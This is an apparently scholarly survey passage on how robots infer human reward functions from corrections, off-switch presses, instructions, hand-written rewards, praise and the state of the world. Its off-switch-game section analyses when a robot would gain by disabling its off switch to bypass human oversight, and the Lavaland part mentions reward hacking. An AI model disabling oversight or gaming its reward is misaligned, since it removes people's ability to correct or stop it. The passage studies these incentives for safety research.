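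Bajcsy and colleagues tested the rule on a seven-jointed JACO2 arm carrying a cup, with ten participants aged 18 to 34 from the Berkeley community, all with technical backgrounds. The robot tilted the cup in one task, carried it too high above the table in another, and moved it over a laptop in the third. Each person did every task twice with the learning robot and twice with one under impedance control, which yields to a push like a spring and then returns to its original path. The order of the two robots varied between people.

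Participants used less force on the learning robot (F = 86.29) and spent less time in contact with it (F = 75.52), and its path was closer to the desired one (F = 21.85; all p < 0.0001). On seven-point scales, participants rated its understanding of the task at 5.10 against 1.70, ease of correction at 5.10 against 1.25, and collaboration at 4.80 against 1.80. They did not find it more predictable. One participant thought that a hard enough push sometimes made the robot "fall into another mode".

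These effects are large, but the baseline is weak, since a robot that returns to a wrong path after every push will need more pushing. The experiment supports learning from corrections in general more than this particular likelihood. The statistical tests on force, time and path had 116 degrees of freedom, which is close to the number of attempts (120) rather than the number of participants (ten), so the p-values probably overstate the certainty. The researchers also chose the objectives, showed participants the desired path beforehand, and gave the robot only two features to weigh, its speed and the one that was wrong.

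Somebody who pushes a cup towards the table will often tilt it a little as well, and the update rule treats the tilt as a preference. Losey and colleagues call this unintended learning, and found that it made the original rule work well in some settings and badly in others. Their remedy is to update only the feature that the correction most probably concerned, so the robot would change its weight on height and ignore the tilt. In a second user study, they compared this with learning from every feature at once, and report that the restriction makes learning more efficient. In simulation, their online method did better than impedance control and better than a robot that bent its path without learning, and almost as well as a full offline solution.

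In the choice model, the restriction reflects the fact that the person did not really choose from all pushes. A person with one hand on a seven-jointed arm cannot pick out the exact displacement they want. One could shrink the choice set or lower beta to allow for this, but a lower beta would reduce the weight on the intended part of the push as much as on the accidental part, so discarding the accidental part is more attractive.

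A person may also correct a robot with several pushes in a row. *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (2021) points out that earlier online methods compare each correction with the robot's previous behaviour and do not consider how the corrections fit together. If a person nudges the arm down and then sideways, the first nudge may make sense only as preparation for the second. The paper's method learns from the whole sequence, which amounts to treating the person as choosing among sequences of pushes.

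### Improved trajectories

Sometimes the person hands back a whole trajectory that improves on the robot's, for example by dragging one waypoint to a new place. By 2015, Ashesh Jain and colleagues had built a learner on this kind of feedback, which treated the improved trajectory as a demonstration and took one small step from it. Jeon and colleagues prefer to treat the feedback as a choice between the improved trajectory and the robot's original, ξ_R, so the comparison formula applies unchanged. The argument for this is that an improved trajectory may still be poor. A person who fixes one waypoint has not searched all possible trajectories, so the learner can safely conclude only that the new path is better than the old one.

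The drawback is that what the robot learns from a correction depends on what it had planned to do. If it planned to cross the rug and the person changes the plan to going around, the probability that the rug matters is 0.78. If it planned to stand still, a correction to the same path around the rug gives no information about the rug, since neither plan touches it. The same path given as a demonstration would have led to a probability of 0.76.

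*Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* treats every correction this way and analyzes the case of a person who never errs. With unlimited feedback, comparisons narrow down the possible reward functions more than corrections do, because a comparison can use any two paths, while the two paths in a correction must start in the same place.

### The off switch

A press of the off switch seems to contain very little information, and Jeon and colleagues remark that earlier work had not spelled out how to learn a reward function from it. Their choice set has two options, "press" and "do nothing". Doing nothing maps to the robot's planned trajectory. A press maps to the trajectory in which the robot does what it had done up to time t and then stays put for the remaining time, ξ_halt. So

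$$P(\text{press} \mid r) = \frac{\exp(\beta\, r(\xi_{\text{halt}}))}{\exp(\beta\, r(\xi_{\text{halt}})) + \exp(\beta\, r(\xi_R))}$$

Suppose the robot heads across and the person presses the switch before it reaches the rug. Halting there is worth 0, the same as standing still. Carrying on is worth 3 if the rug does not matter and -1 if it does, so the chance of a press is 0.047 if the rug does not matter and 0.731 if it does. The press raises the probability that the rug matters from 0.5 to 0.731 / (0.731 + 0.047), or 0.94. A demonstration of standing still raised it only to 0.76, because the demonstrator could also have gone around.

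The press is strong evidence against the robot's plan but weak evidence about what was wrong with it. Under the earlier hypothesis that the trip is not worth making, going across is worth -4 and the chance of a press is 0.98, higher than if the rug matters. If all three hypotheses are equally likely beforehand, the posterior after a press is 0.56 that the trip is not worth making, 0.42 that the rug matters and 0.03 that neither is true.

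*Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching* proves a general version of this. The halted path and the planned path are the same until the press, so the difference between them involves only features that the planned path visits. However many times someone stops the robot on the way across, it can't learn from those stops about something found only on the way around. Of the four kinds of feedback in the paper's analysis, stops left the most ambiguity, with either five queries or unlimited queries. They did better in a simulated grid with lava, where touching lava had by far the largest penalty. When the learner drew its queries at random, stops beat comparisons, because a stop comes just before the robot enters the lava, while two random paths rarely differ in whether they touch it. The teacher in these experiments was a program that made no mistakes.

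Doing nothing is also a choice, so if the person lets the robot continue, the probability that the rug matters falls to 0.22. The probability that it doesn't matter is then 0.78, just above the 0.75 at which the robot should cross. The person's silence is therefore enough to send the robot over the rug, which is reasonable if they were watching and could reach the switch, but not if they were in the next room. The robot should also draw a different conclusion from a press of the switch if the person could have corrected the robot instead.

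### The off-switch game

The idea of treating the switch as a choice comes from *The Off-Switch Game* (2016) by Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan, Pieter Abbeel and Stuart Russell, who asked whether a robot would let a person switch it off. The robot can take an action and bypass human oversight, for example by disabling the switch. It can also shut itself down, which is worth 0, or wait and let the person decide. The robot has the same goal as the person, but it does not know how much the action is worth to them. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes this uncertainty as a chance move before the game that sets the action's value and reveals it only to the person.

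If the person always decides correctly, waiting is worth the average of max(U, 0), where U is the action's value, because the person blocks the action whenever U is negative. Waiting is therefore never worth less than acting or shutting down, and it is worth more than either if the robot thinks U could be positive or negative. For example, if crossing the rug is the robot's only available action and is equally likely to be worth 3 or -1, acting is worth 1 on average, shutting down is worth 0 and waiting is worth 1.5.

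Waiting is worth less to the robot if the person sometimes errs. With beta at 1, the person lets the robot cross 95% of the time if the rug does not matter and 27% of the time if it does, and waiting is worth 1.29, which is still more than acting. But if the robot is sure the rug does not matter, waiting is worth 2.86 and acting is worth 3, so the robot does better by disabling the switch. Acting becomes better than waiting once the robot is about 84% sure. In *The Off-Switch Game*, the robot's positive incentive to leave the switch alone therefore depends on two assumptions together, that the person is somewhat rational and that the robot is uncertain about what the person wants.

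Later work has kept this result and made the robot's uncertainty more realistic. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), the person first communicates a preference, and the robot uses a machine-learning model to estimate the person's utilities from it before deciding. The robot never disables the switch if the person is fully rational. Otherwise, it leaves the switch working only if it is uncertain about those utilities, so a system whose learned model cannot represent uncertainty may disable it. Uncertainty does not guarantee that the robot leaves the switch working, as the robot that is 84% sure illustrates.

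Jeon and colleagues took the person's choice in the off-switch game, between letting the robot act and stopping it, and extended it over time. In the game, the robot has one action and the person has one chance to stop it. In the 2020 version, the robot is partway along a trajectory, and the person chooses between letting it finish and making it stay where it is. The game is about whether the robot should defer, while reward-rational choice is about what it should learn after deferring so that it avoids repeating the mistake. A robot that learns from being stopped still needs the game's incentive to leave its off switch connected.

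### Three models of the same press

The two-option model isn't the only way to read a press. Ghosal and colleagues assume that the person can see the robot's planned path and picks the moment at which to end it. The choice set contains every stopping time, and each one maps to the part of the path before it:

$$P(t \mid r) = \frac{\exp(\beta\, r(\xi_R^{0:t}))}{\sum_{k=0}^{T} \exp(\beta\, r(\xi_R^{0:k}))}$$

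Letting the robot finish is the option t = T. Nothing happens after a stop in this model, whereas in the two-option model the robot stays where it stopped and collects the reward for being there, positive or negative.

Baur, Metz and colleagues (2026), in *MAVRL*, drop the choice set and model a person who runs out of patience. At each step t, the robot's regret Δ_t is the value of the best action it could have taken minus the value of the action it took. The hazard, which is the chance that the person stops the robot at step τ if they have not done so already, rises with the regret so far:

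$$h(\tau) = 1 - \exp\left(-\lambda \sum_{t=1}^{\tau} \rho^{\,\tau - t}\, \Delta_t\right)$$

λ sets how unforgiving the person is, and ρ, between 0 and 1, sets how slowly they forget earlier mistakes. The probability of a stop at step τ is h(τ) times the probability of no stop at any earlier step. If the run ends without a stop, the learner uses the probability of no stop at any step, as statisticians do with patients who outlive a study.

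To compare the models, we can divide the crossing in the rug example into four time steps. After the first step the robot is still on bare floor, after the second and third it is on the rug, and after the fourth it is at the goal. The goal is worth 3, and each step on the rug subtracts 2 if the rug matters, so crossing is still worth 3 if the rug doesn't matter and -1 if it does. For the regret model, we assume that the robot can't turn back once it is on the rug. If the rug matters, stepping onto it gives a regret of 3, the difference in value between going around and crossing. If the rug doesn't matter, crossing is the best option, so there is never any regret. We use λ = 1/3 and ρ = 1. The table gives the probability that the rug matters after each thing the person might do, starting from 0.5.

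| What the person does | Two options | All stopping times | Accumulated regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stops the robot before the rug | 0.94 | 0.94 | No answer |
| Stops it after one step on the rug | 0.12 | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| Stops it after two steps on the rug | 0.12 | 0.22 | 1.00 |
| Never stops it | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.12 |

The models differ most on a late stop. In the two-option model, a robot that stops on the rug stays there. A person who minded it being on the rug would have let it carry on and get off, so the learner takes the stop as evidence that the rug does not matter. The inference follows from the grounding, but the grounding is wrong, because in practice people who switch off a robot on their rug then pick it up.

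Ghosal and colleagues' version avoids the problem by ending the trajectory at the press. After two steps on the rug, though, the damage is done and the goal is one step away, so stopping lowers the total reward by 3 whether the rug matters or not. The press is then no evidence about the rug, and the 0.22 reflects only that the person had let the robot get that far. The model doesn't account for slow reactions, so it treats someone who reached for the switch at the edge of the rug and hit it two steps later as having chosen that moment.

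The regret model handles slow reactions best, since the hazard stays high after the mistake. If the rug matters, the person stops the robot after the first step on the rug 63% of the time and after the second 23% of the time. But the model gives a press zero probability if there has been no regret. One accidental press on a robot that was doing everything right would therefore make the learner permanently certain that the rug matters. A press before the rug has probability zero under both hypotheses, which leaves the learner with no posterior. This is a serious omission, because people often switch a machine off to prevent something that has not happened yet. A learner with a continuous range of reward functions could always find some that imply regret, but it would have to attribute the press to steps already taken, when the reason may be the next step.

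A stop also means different things in the two models. In the two-option model, it means that carrying on is worse than halting, while in the regret model it means that the robot has done worse than it could have. If the rug does not matter and the robot goes around it anyway, its regret is 1, even though going around is worth 2 and halting is worth 0. Once that regret has built up, the regret model gives a 28% chance of a stop at every step, compared with 12% in the two-option model.

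The inference from silence also depends on details. With two options, the learner has to decide how many times the person made the choice. If the person had two chances to press before the robot reached the rug and the learner counts both, silence lowers the probability that the rug matters to 0.07 instead of 0.22, and dividing time more finely lowers it further. In the regret model, the steps before the rug make no difference because no regret has built up, but forgetting changes the result. With ρ at 0.1, the value in Baur and colleagues' simulations, the probability after silence is 0.25 instead of 0.12.

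None of the three papers provides evidence about which model fits people best. Ghosal and colleagues tested demonstrations and comparisons on people, but stops only in simulation, and Jeon and colleagues gave a likelihood for the off switch without testing it on anyone. Baur and colleagues generated their stops from the same hazard model they used for learning, which makes the learner's job easier than it would be with people. In these simulations, stops identified bad regions well but gave little guidance about where to go instead. In a grid where reward was rare, adding 256 stops to a single demonstration raised the resulting policy's score from 95 to 100, on a scale where 0 is random behaviour and 100 is a policy trained on the true reward function. When Baur and colleagues held the total amount of feedback fixed, one informative kind of feedback often beat a mixture on the grids, so some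 of the benefit of adding stops probably came from having more data.

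## Instructions, hand-written rewards, praise and punishment

Unlike a push or a press of the off switch, an instruction, a reward function written in code or a word of praise does not change what the robot does, so the grounding function has to supply all of the behaviour that the learner scores.

### What an instruction grounds to

Jeon and colleagues take the choice set for language to be Λ, the instructions a person might give in the situation. They ground each instruction λ to the uniform distribution over G(λ), the set of trajectories consistent with it, so its value in the choice formula is the average reward of those trajectories.

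Suppose the person in the rug example can say three things. "Keep off the rug" is consistent with both going around it and standing still, while each of the other two is consistent with only one trajectory.

| Utterance | Average reward if the rug does not matter | Average reward if it matters | Chance of saying it if the rug does not matter | Chance of saying it if it matters | Probability that the rug matters after hearing it |
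|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Keep off the rug" | 1 | 1 | 0.114 | 0.665 | 0.85 |
| "Go across the rug" | 3 | -1 | 0.844 | 0.090 | 0.10 |
| "Stay where you are" | 0 | 0 | 0.042 | 0.245 | 0.85 |

"Keep off the rug" raises the probability that the rug matters from 0.5 to 0.85. The instruction is worth 1 whether or not the rug matters, so all the evidence comes from the person not telling the robot to go across it, as they probably would have if the rug did not matter. "Stay where you are" raises the probability to 0.85 for the same reason, even though it does not mention the rug.

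In that second result, a robot told to stay where it is concludes that the rug probably matters and then goes around it, because going around is worth 2 under both hypotheses. The model treats an instruction as evidence about the reward function, not as an order, so a robot can obey only if it has a hypothesis under which obeying is best. If we add the earlier hypothesis that the trip is not worth making, and give all three equal prior odds, the robot obeys. "Stay where you are" then gives that hypothesis a probability of 0.68, and going around has an average value of -0.05, slightly worse than standing still.

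The list of alternatives matters as much as the sentence the person says. If the person could also have said "go around the rug", hearing "keep off the rug" gives a probability of only 0.73.

The uniform distribution is a convenient default, and Jeon and colleagues allow for others. One reviewer of their paper asked about "prefer to avoid water", which seems to weight trajectories without ruling any out. If the learner assumes that a robot told to keep off the rug would go around it 90% of the time, the sentence is worth 1.8 and the probability that the rug matters is 0.79 instead of 0.85. The same reviewer thought it inefficient to consider every trajectory consistent with a sentence. Identifying those trajectories is also a hard problem, which reward-rational choice assumes is already solved.

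### Is this the rational speech acts model?

Jeon and colleagues claim that their treatment of language is equivalent to the rational speech acts model, a standard account in cognitive science of how listeners get more from a sentence than its literal meaning. If Alice announces that she ate some of the cookies, Bob concludes that she did not eat all of them, because then she would have said "all". The model has three steps, where u is an utterance and w is the state of the world:

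$$P_0(w \mid u) \propto [\,u \text{ is true of } w\,]\, P(w), \qquad P_1(u \mid w) \propto \exp(\beta\, U(u,w)), \qquad P_2(w \mid u) \propto P_1(u \mid w)\, P(w)$$

P₀ is a literal listener, who only rules out states in which the utterance is false. P₁ is a speaker who chooses noisily among utterances according to their utility U. P₂ is a pragmatic listener, who infers the state from the speaker's choice.

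These are the equations of reward-rational choice if U is the average reward of the behaviour that the utterance produces in a literal listener. Usually, though, U is informativeness, log P₀(w | u), which rewards the speaker for making the listener believe the truth, whatever the listener then does.

The rug example shows the difference. Let w be the trajectory the person wants, with all three equally likely beforehand. An informative speaker who wants the robot to go around always says "keep off the rug", because the other two sentences are false of that trajectory and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. A speaker who wants the robot to stand still says "stay where you are" two thirds of the time and "keep off the rug" one third. A pragmatic listener who hears "keep off the rug" therefore gives going around a probability of 0.75. Jeon and colleagues want the same kind of inference when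 they point out that a person who says not to go into the water probably doesn't want the robot to do nothing.

A speaker scored on reward is less strict about truth than an informative speaker. If the rug matters, the reward-scored speaker says "keep off the rug" only 67% of the time and tells the robot to go across it 9% of the time. An informative speaker whose wishes follow the best trajectory would never give an instruction that contradicts it, so hearing "keep off the rug" would make the listener certain that the rug matters. The claim of equivalence is therefore right about the structure of the model but wrong about its most common version.

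Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2021), in *Extending rational models of communication from beliefs to actions*, simulated both kinds of speaker to find out when they differ. In a reference game, where one object is the target and the others are worth nothing, they chose the same messages. Most earlier work used games like this, so it could not tell the two apart. The researchers then gave every object some value, the sum of a value for its colour and a value for its shape. The speaker could send one message assigning a value to one feature, and the message could be false. These are the averages over all 84 possible sets of three objects:

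| Speaker scored on | True messages | Listener's reward on the current set | Listener's reward on all sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informativeness | 100% | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| Listener's reward | 36% | 1.28 | 0.52 |

The speaker that is scored on reward exaggerates. Telling the listener that circles are worth more than they are can lead the listener to a good choice, but the false belief does harm later. When the researchers had this speaker consider more of the choices the listener might face, it became more truthful.

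### How people talk about rewards

People are somewhere in between. Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2022), in *How to talk so AI will learn*, asked 99 online participants to guide tourists who were picking mushrooms. Participants could give an instruction, such as "pick the spotted red mushroom", or a description, such as "blue mushrooms are worth -2". Each tourist would visit a patch that the participant could see, then zero, one or three unknown patches.

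A description does not pick out a trajectory, so G(λ) cannot ground it. The researchers grounded it instead to the choices of a literal listener who believed it. They scored each utterance by

$$U(u) = \frac{1}{H}\, U_{\text{present}}(u) + \left(1 - \frac{1}{H}\right) U_{\text{future}}(u)$$

where the horizon H is the number of patches the tourist will visit, U_present is the listener's expected reward in the visible patch and U_future is the average over all possible patches. With H at 1, only the visible patch counts, and an instruction does best. At longer horizons a description does better because it still applies when the recommended mushroom isn't there.

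The 99 participants behaved much as this predicts, and 96 of them used both instructions and descriptions, favouring instructions when H was 1 and descriptions otherwise. From their 2,772 utterances, a literal listener earned an average future reward of 0.79. A pragmatic listener, which inferred the guide's reward function with the choice model, earned 0.93 if it knew the horizon and 0.94 if it also inferred the horizon. The researchers chose the beta for these listeners by its performance on the same utterances, which helps the pragmatic listeners a little. They also used each listener's conclusions as the starting point for learning by trial and error. After 25 choices, regret against always choosing the best mushroom on offer was 12.14 with no advice, 10.23 for the literal listener and 9.42 for the pragmatic listener that knew the horizon.

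However, participants regularly chose true descriptions over exaggerated ones that would have earned the tourist more. A speaker scored only on reward has no reason to do this. The researchers conclude that their reward objective is too weak and suggest adding an informative one. This would let a listener draw stronger conclusions from descriptions. With the reward objective alone, the pragmatic listeners had gained little over the literal one.

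A listener can also assume the wrong horizon. *Linguistic communication as (inverse) reward design* (Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues, 2022) simulated guides who cared only about the visible patch and listeners who assumed the guides were giving general advice. These listeners overgeneralised and did worse than literal listeners. Listeners who inferred the horizon along with the reward function avoided this loss, but drew more cautious conclusions.

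A further problem is that grounding throws away the wording. Suppose the only expensive flight on offer is also the only JetBlue flight. "The JetBlue flight" and "the expensive flight" then ground to the same trajectory, so the formula gives them equal probability under every reward function and the learner draws the same conclusion from both. A human assistant would not. Lin, Fried and colleagues (2022), in *Inferring Rewards from Language in Context*, kept the wording by giving the speaker two aims:

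$$P(u \mid r) = \alpha\, P_{\text{action}}(u \mid r) + (1 - \alpha)\, P_{\text{reward}}(u \mid r)$$

The first term covers utterances that get the listener to choose a good flight now, with the flight chosen by the Boltzmann-rational formula (in practice with infinite beta). The second covers utterances that describe the speaker's preferences regardless of which flights are available. Both terms use neural networks trained on what people said. Lin and colleagues collected 2,568 utterances from pairs of people playing a booking game, in which one player had eight preference weights and the other had to book flights that suited those preferences.

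They then measured how often the inferred preferences picked the right flight from three in new sets, where guessing would be right a third of the time. The model with only the first term scored 52.8%, the model with only the second scored 57.8%, and the model with both scored 59.1%. Each figure has a standard error of about one point, but the combined model beat both others at the 5% level in paired tests. The test games were the 91 in which the human players had scored highest, so these utterances were probably clearer than most. Most of the improvement over the first model came from the wording, so a grounding that keeps only the flight loses useful information about preferences.

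### A hand-written reward as evidence

A reward function that a designer writes by hand is also a message. The 2022 simulation paper by Sumers and colleagues shows that when the horizon is known, the pragmatic listener performs the same calculation as inverse reward design. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues introduced that method for robots in *Inverse Reward Design* (2017), which starts from the fact that designers write reward functions with particular situations in mind. A designer who expects grass and dirt will penalise grass and forget lava, and a robot that takes the function literally may drive into lava.

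The written function, which they call a proxy, is a choice from the set of functions the designer could have written. It grounds to the behaviour it produces in the training environment, the one the designer had in mind:

$$P(\tilde r \mid r, \tilde M) \propto \exp\left(\beta\, \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim \pi(\xi \mid \tilde r, \tilde M)}[r(\xi)]\right)$$

Here r̃ is the proxy, M̃ is the training environment, and π is the distribution over trajectories of a robot that optimises r̃ in M̃. If two candidates for the true reward function assign the same values to behaviour in training, any given proxy is equally likely under both, so the choice of proxy gives no evidence for one over the other.

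Suppose the designer of the rug robot tests it in a bare room and writes a reward function that sends it straight to the goal. Going straight is worth 3 in that room whether or not the person would mind the robot crossing a rug, so the probability that the rug matters stays at 0.5. At that probability, the robot goes around a rug when it meets one, while a robot that took the reward function literally would cross it. Now suppose the training room had contained a rug, and the designer had chosen between a function with a rug penalty, which sends the robot around, and one without it, which sends the robot across. Leaving the penalty out would have lowered the probability that the rug matters to 0.06, because the designer, unlike in the bare room, would have had a reason to notice the omission.

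Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method in Lavaland, a simulated grid in which a robot must reach a target quickly, stay off grass and avoid lava. Training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass. Test maps were 66.5% dirt, 28.5% grass and 5% lava. In the simplest version, the robot had a feature for each type of terrain, including lava, and the proxy reward's weight on lava was arbitrary. Another version imitated reward hacking, in which a system scores well without doing what the designer wanted. Two sensors gave matching readings for all terrain in training, but in the test one sensor's readings for lava matched those for the target and the other's matched those for grass.

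Two harder versions had no lava feature. The robot received 50 numbers for each cell, drawn from a distribution that depended on the terrain. In one version, the researchers fitted a linear reward to 1,000 samples of dirt, grass and target, valued at 0.1, -0.2 and 1. In the other, they trained a classifier to recognise the three known terrains and defined the reward on its output.

The experiments measured the share of runs in which the robot entered lava. In both simple versions, the robot that inferred the true reward entered lava less often than the one that took its reward literally. It also avoided lava when it had only the raw numbers. Both robots did much worse with the classifier, which sometimes labelled lava as the target before either robot could assess it.

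The researchers also changed how the robot planned. Instead of maximising average reward, it drew samples from its posterior and chose the path with the highest worst-case reward across them. Both rules lead to the same choice in the rug example, where an unfamiliar rug is either harmless or bad. But if the robot also thought that the person might like it to use the rug, making crossing worth 7, and gave the three hypotheses equal odds, crossing would have an average value of 3. A robot maximising average reward would then cross, while one planning for the worst case would still go around. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues admit that the worst-case robot also avoids unfamiliar good things, such as a pot of gold.

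No human designer took part in these experiments. The researchers drew the proxies at random in the simple versions and set them by hand in the others. They also assumed that reward functions are linear and that designers' errors are not systematic, but real designers may well make the same mistake repeatedly. The results show that the inference works when the designer's mistakes fit the model, but provide little evidence about whether real designers' mistakes fit it.

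The posterior is hard to compute because its denominator includes every reward function the designer could have written, and the robot must solve a planning problem to find the behaviour each one produces. There are two approximations. The first uses only a random sample of these functions. The second works out how the robot would behave in training under the proxy and treats that behaviour as beta demonstrations, where beta is higher for a more reliable designer. The second approximation replaces the set of possible proxies with the set of possible trajectories.

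*Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) points out that the set of possible proxies need not match the set of possible true rewards. A designer might want something complicated but have only a few simple functions to choose from. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) lets the designer write a separate proxy for each training environment and multiplies the likelihoods, assuming that the proxies are independent given the true reward. In both papers, the proxy depends on the environment the designer had in mind. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026), by contrast, assumes that the proxy is independent of the environment given the true reward. That assumption suits a designer who writes down values in the abstract, but not one who adjusts the proxy until the robot behaves well in a particular room.

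Even a good proxy reward can fail to determine how a robot should behave in new environments. Jeon and colleagues describe a robot arm that has to balance efficiency against its distance from a table and from a person, with 1,371 candidate sets of weights. A proxy with equal weights gave the right paths in two training environments. Some sets of weights that did equally well there brought the arm too close to the person or the table in two new environments.

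### Why praise is not a number

*Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017) reports that robots in earlier work often fell into loops that collected praise over and over. These robots used the simplest method, which counts praise as a reward of +1 and a scolding as -1 and maximises the total. A learner called TAMER does not plan for future praise, but it still treats each signal as a sample of how good the last action was, and it can unlearn what it was praised for.

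The researchers showed this with a small wheeled robot. They taught it to stay still in front of a ball by giving many rewards in quick succession, and to drive forward when it saw a cylinder. When both objects were in view, the robot correctly stayed still. They then rewarded it once for staying, and it drove forward. The single reward was smaller than the earlier total, so it lowered the robot's estimate of the value of staying.

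Their main evidence comes from an experiment in which online participants trained a virtual dog to reach a yellow square as fast as possible without crossing green ones. The researchers told each participant that the dog was already "bad", "alright" or "good" at the task. In the first two rounds the dog walked straight through the green, took a safe detour or took the best path, depending on the group. In the third round every dog took the safe detour. Participants rated each step on a slider from -50 (a mild electric shock) to 50 (praise and treats), and the researchers compared the ratings for the first step of the third round.

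| Dog's earlier behaviour | Mean rating | Median rating |
|---|---|---|
| Bad | 9.8 | 24 |
| Alright | -18.3 | -23.5 |
| Good | -10.8 | -18 |

People tended to reward the same step from a dog that had been bad and punish it from the others. The "bad" group differed from each of the other two (p < 0.01), which did not differ significantly from each other.

MacGlashan and colleagues model this feedback as the advantage, A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s), which is how much better an action is than the learner's current behaviour. If the robot in the rug example usually stands still, going around has an advantage of 2 and earns praise. If it usually crosses a rug that does not matter, going around has an advantage of -1 and earns a scolding. Their algorithm, COACH, adjusts the robot's behaviour directly from the feedback, without inferring a reward function. One of the researchers used it to teach a robot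 five behaviours in under two minutes each. *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (2021) proves that a variant of COACH converges if the trainer's feedback equals the advantage.

### Punishment as a choice

Reward-rational choice uses the same finding to infer a reward function. Jeon and colleagues model the person as choosing between praise and punishment. They map praise to what the robot did and punishment to what the person expected it to do, so the comparison formula applies to those two trajectories.

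The model uses only the sign of the feedback, which avoids numerical ratings, a kind of feedback that fits it badly. If the robot crosses the rug, the person expected it to go around and they punish it, the probability that the rug matters is 0.78. The result is the same as for the comparison, but here nobody observes the second path. The learner has to guess it, and the guess can matter more than the punishment, as this table of the probability that the rug matters shows:

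| What the robot did before the punishment | Person expected across | Person expected around | Person expected still |
|---|---|---|---|
| Across | 0.50 | 0.78 | 0.94 |
| Around | 0.06 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Still | 0.22 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

A learner can treat the expectation as unknown and average over it. If the person is equally likely to have expected the robot to go around or to stand still, punishing it for crossing gives a probability of 0.84 that the rug matters. But the expectation may also depend on the reward function. Someone who always expects the best path would expect the robot to cross a rug that does not matter and to go around one that does. Punishment for crossing would then give only 0.66, because in the model, people punish the robot half the time even when it does what they expected.

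The virtual dog study does not match that coin flip. If participants whose dog had been "alright" expected more of the same, the model predicts as much praise as punishment, and the advantage predicts a rating of zero. Their median rating was -23.5. Perhaps they expected the dog to improve after two rounds of training, judged it against the best path, or punished it to teach it something. The dog's record explains the difference between the groups, but a learner that used the record alone to infer the person's expectation would misread the "alright" group.

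## The state of the world as a choice

People also leave evidence of what they want without giving any feedback. In Jeon and colleagues' example, a robot can reach its goal by a paved path or over a pristine carpet. People have been living there, so they must have kept off the carpet on purpose. The robot should probably keep off it too, even though it never saw them walk.

The idea comes from *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019), which addresses a gap in hand-written reward functions. A designer has to specify what the robot should leave alone as well as what it should do, and it is easy to forget the things to leave alone because the world already satisfies those preferences. Someone who sends a robot to the far door doesn't think to mention the vase in the way. But the vase is still intact after they have lived with it for a while,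 which suggests they care about it, since otherwise they would probably have knocked it over by now.

The usual alternative is to penalise the robot for changing things, including things the person wants changed. Shah and Krasheninnikov (2019), in *Learning preferences by looking at the world*, imagine a robot that goes out to buy coffee instead of making it, because making it would affect the water and the coffee maker.

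### Summing over possible pasts

The learner sees the state s in which the person left the world, but not the trajectory that led there. It assumes the person was Boltzmann-rational, choosing each action by its soft Q-value, and adds up the probabilities of all the trajectories that end in s:

$$P(s \mid r) = \sum_{\xi \text{ ending in } s} P(\xi \mid r)$$

In the rug example, suppose that crossing the rug marks it and that the person had one chance to make a trip before the robot arrived. The robot finds a clean rug, so the person either went around or stood still. If the rug does not matter, the probability of a clean rug is 0.259 + 0.035 = 0.295 (the parts are rounded). If the rug matters, it is 0.844 + 0.114 = 0.958. The probability that the rug matters therefore rises from 0.5 to 0.76, exactly as it would if the robot had watched the person go around.

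The state usually gives less information than watching the person would. If we bring back the hypothesis that the trip is not worth making and give all three hypotheses equal prior probability, a robot that sees a clean rug assigns probability 0.43 to the rug mattering and 0.44 to the trip not being worth making. It can't tell a careful person from one who stayed put. If it had seen the person go around the rug, those probabilities would have been 0.62 and 0.19.

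There are usually too many possible pasts to list, so Shah and colleagues use an algorithm they call Reward Learning by Simulating the Past. It assumes a linear reward function with known features and unknown weights θ, and climbs the gradient of the log-likelihood:

$$\nabla_\theta \log P(s \mid \theta) = \sum_{\xi \text{ ending in } s} P(\xi \mid s, \theta)\, \nabla_\theta \log P(\xi \mid \theta)$$

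Each gradient on the right is the one a learner would use if it had seen ξ as a demonstration. When actions have deterministic outcomes, this gradient is the features of ξ minus the features expected from a person with weights θ. The algorithm in effect treats every possible past as a demonstration, weighted by its probability given the state. It computes the expected features in a backward pass through time. A forward pass then tracks, for each state, its probability and the gradient accumulated on the way there. The computation grows with the number of states and steps, not with the number of trajectories.

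If the value of crossing the rug is the only unknown weight, the gradient is minus the probability of crossing, because no past that leaves a clean rug includes a crossing. The gradient is -0.705 if the current estimate is 3 and -0.042 if it is -1. It never reaches zero, so the likelihood alone would push the estimate down forever. Shah and colleagues prevent this by adding a bell-shaped prior over the weights, so the inferred strength of a dislike depends partly on the prior. Their algorithm returns a single best estimate. They also wrote a sampling version that approximates the whole posterior, but it was slower and noisier in initial tests.

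### What the robot inferred

Shah and colleagues tested the algorithm in small grid worlds where a person called Alice had been acting. In each world, they gave the robot a reward function that left out something Alice cared about, and the robot added the reward it had inferred. They tuned the relative weight of the two rewards for every method they compared. They also told the robot where Alice had started, how the world worked and which features might matter, such as the number of broken vases.

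| World | What the robot found | What it inferred | What it did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Room with a vase | An intact vase near Alice's route | Broken vases are bad, carpets slightly good | Went around the vase |
| Toy train | A working train and an intact vase | Breaking either is bad; the train's position is irrelevant | Avoided both |
| Apples | Two apples in a basket that had been empty | Apples are good in the basket and bad on the tree | Picked apples, with no instruction to do so |
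| Batteries | A running train and one battery of the original two | A running train is good, spare batteries are bad | Put the battery in the train |
| Far-away vase | An intact vase nowhere near Alice's route | Almost nothing about vases | Broke the vase |

One rival method penalised any departure from the features of the initial state. An agent using it protected both vases, but in the train world it immediately broke the train to stop it from moving. Another method penalised making states unreachable, and an agent using it did not break the train. Under both methods, the agent failed to pick apples, and it failed to deliver the battery when the specified reward left out the train.

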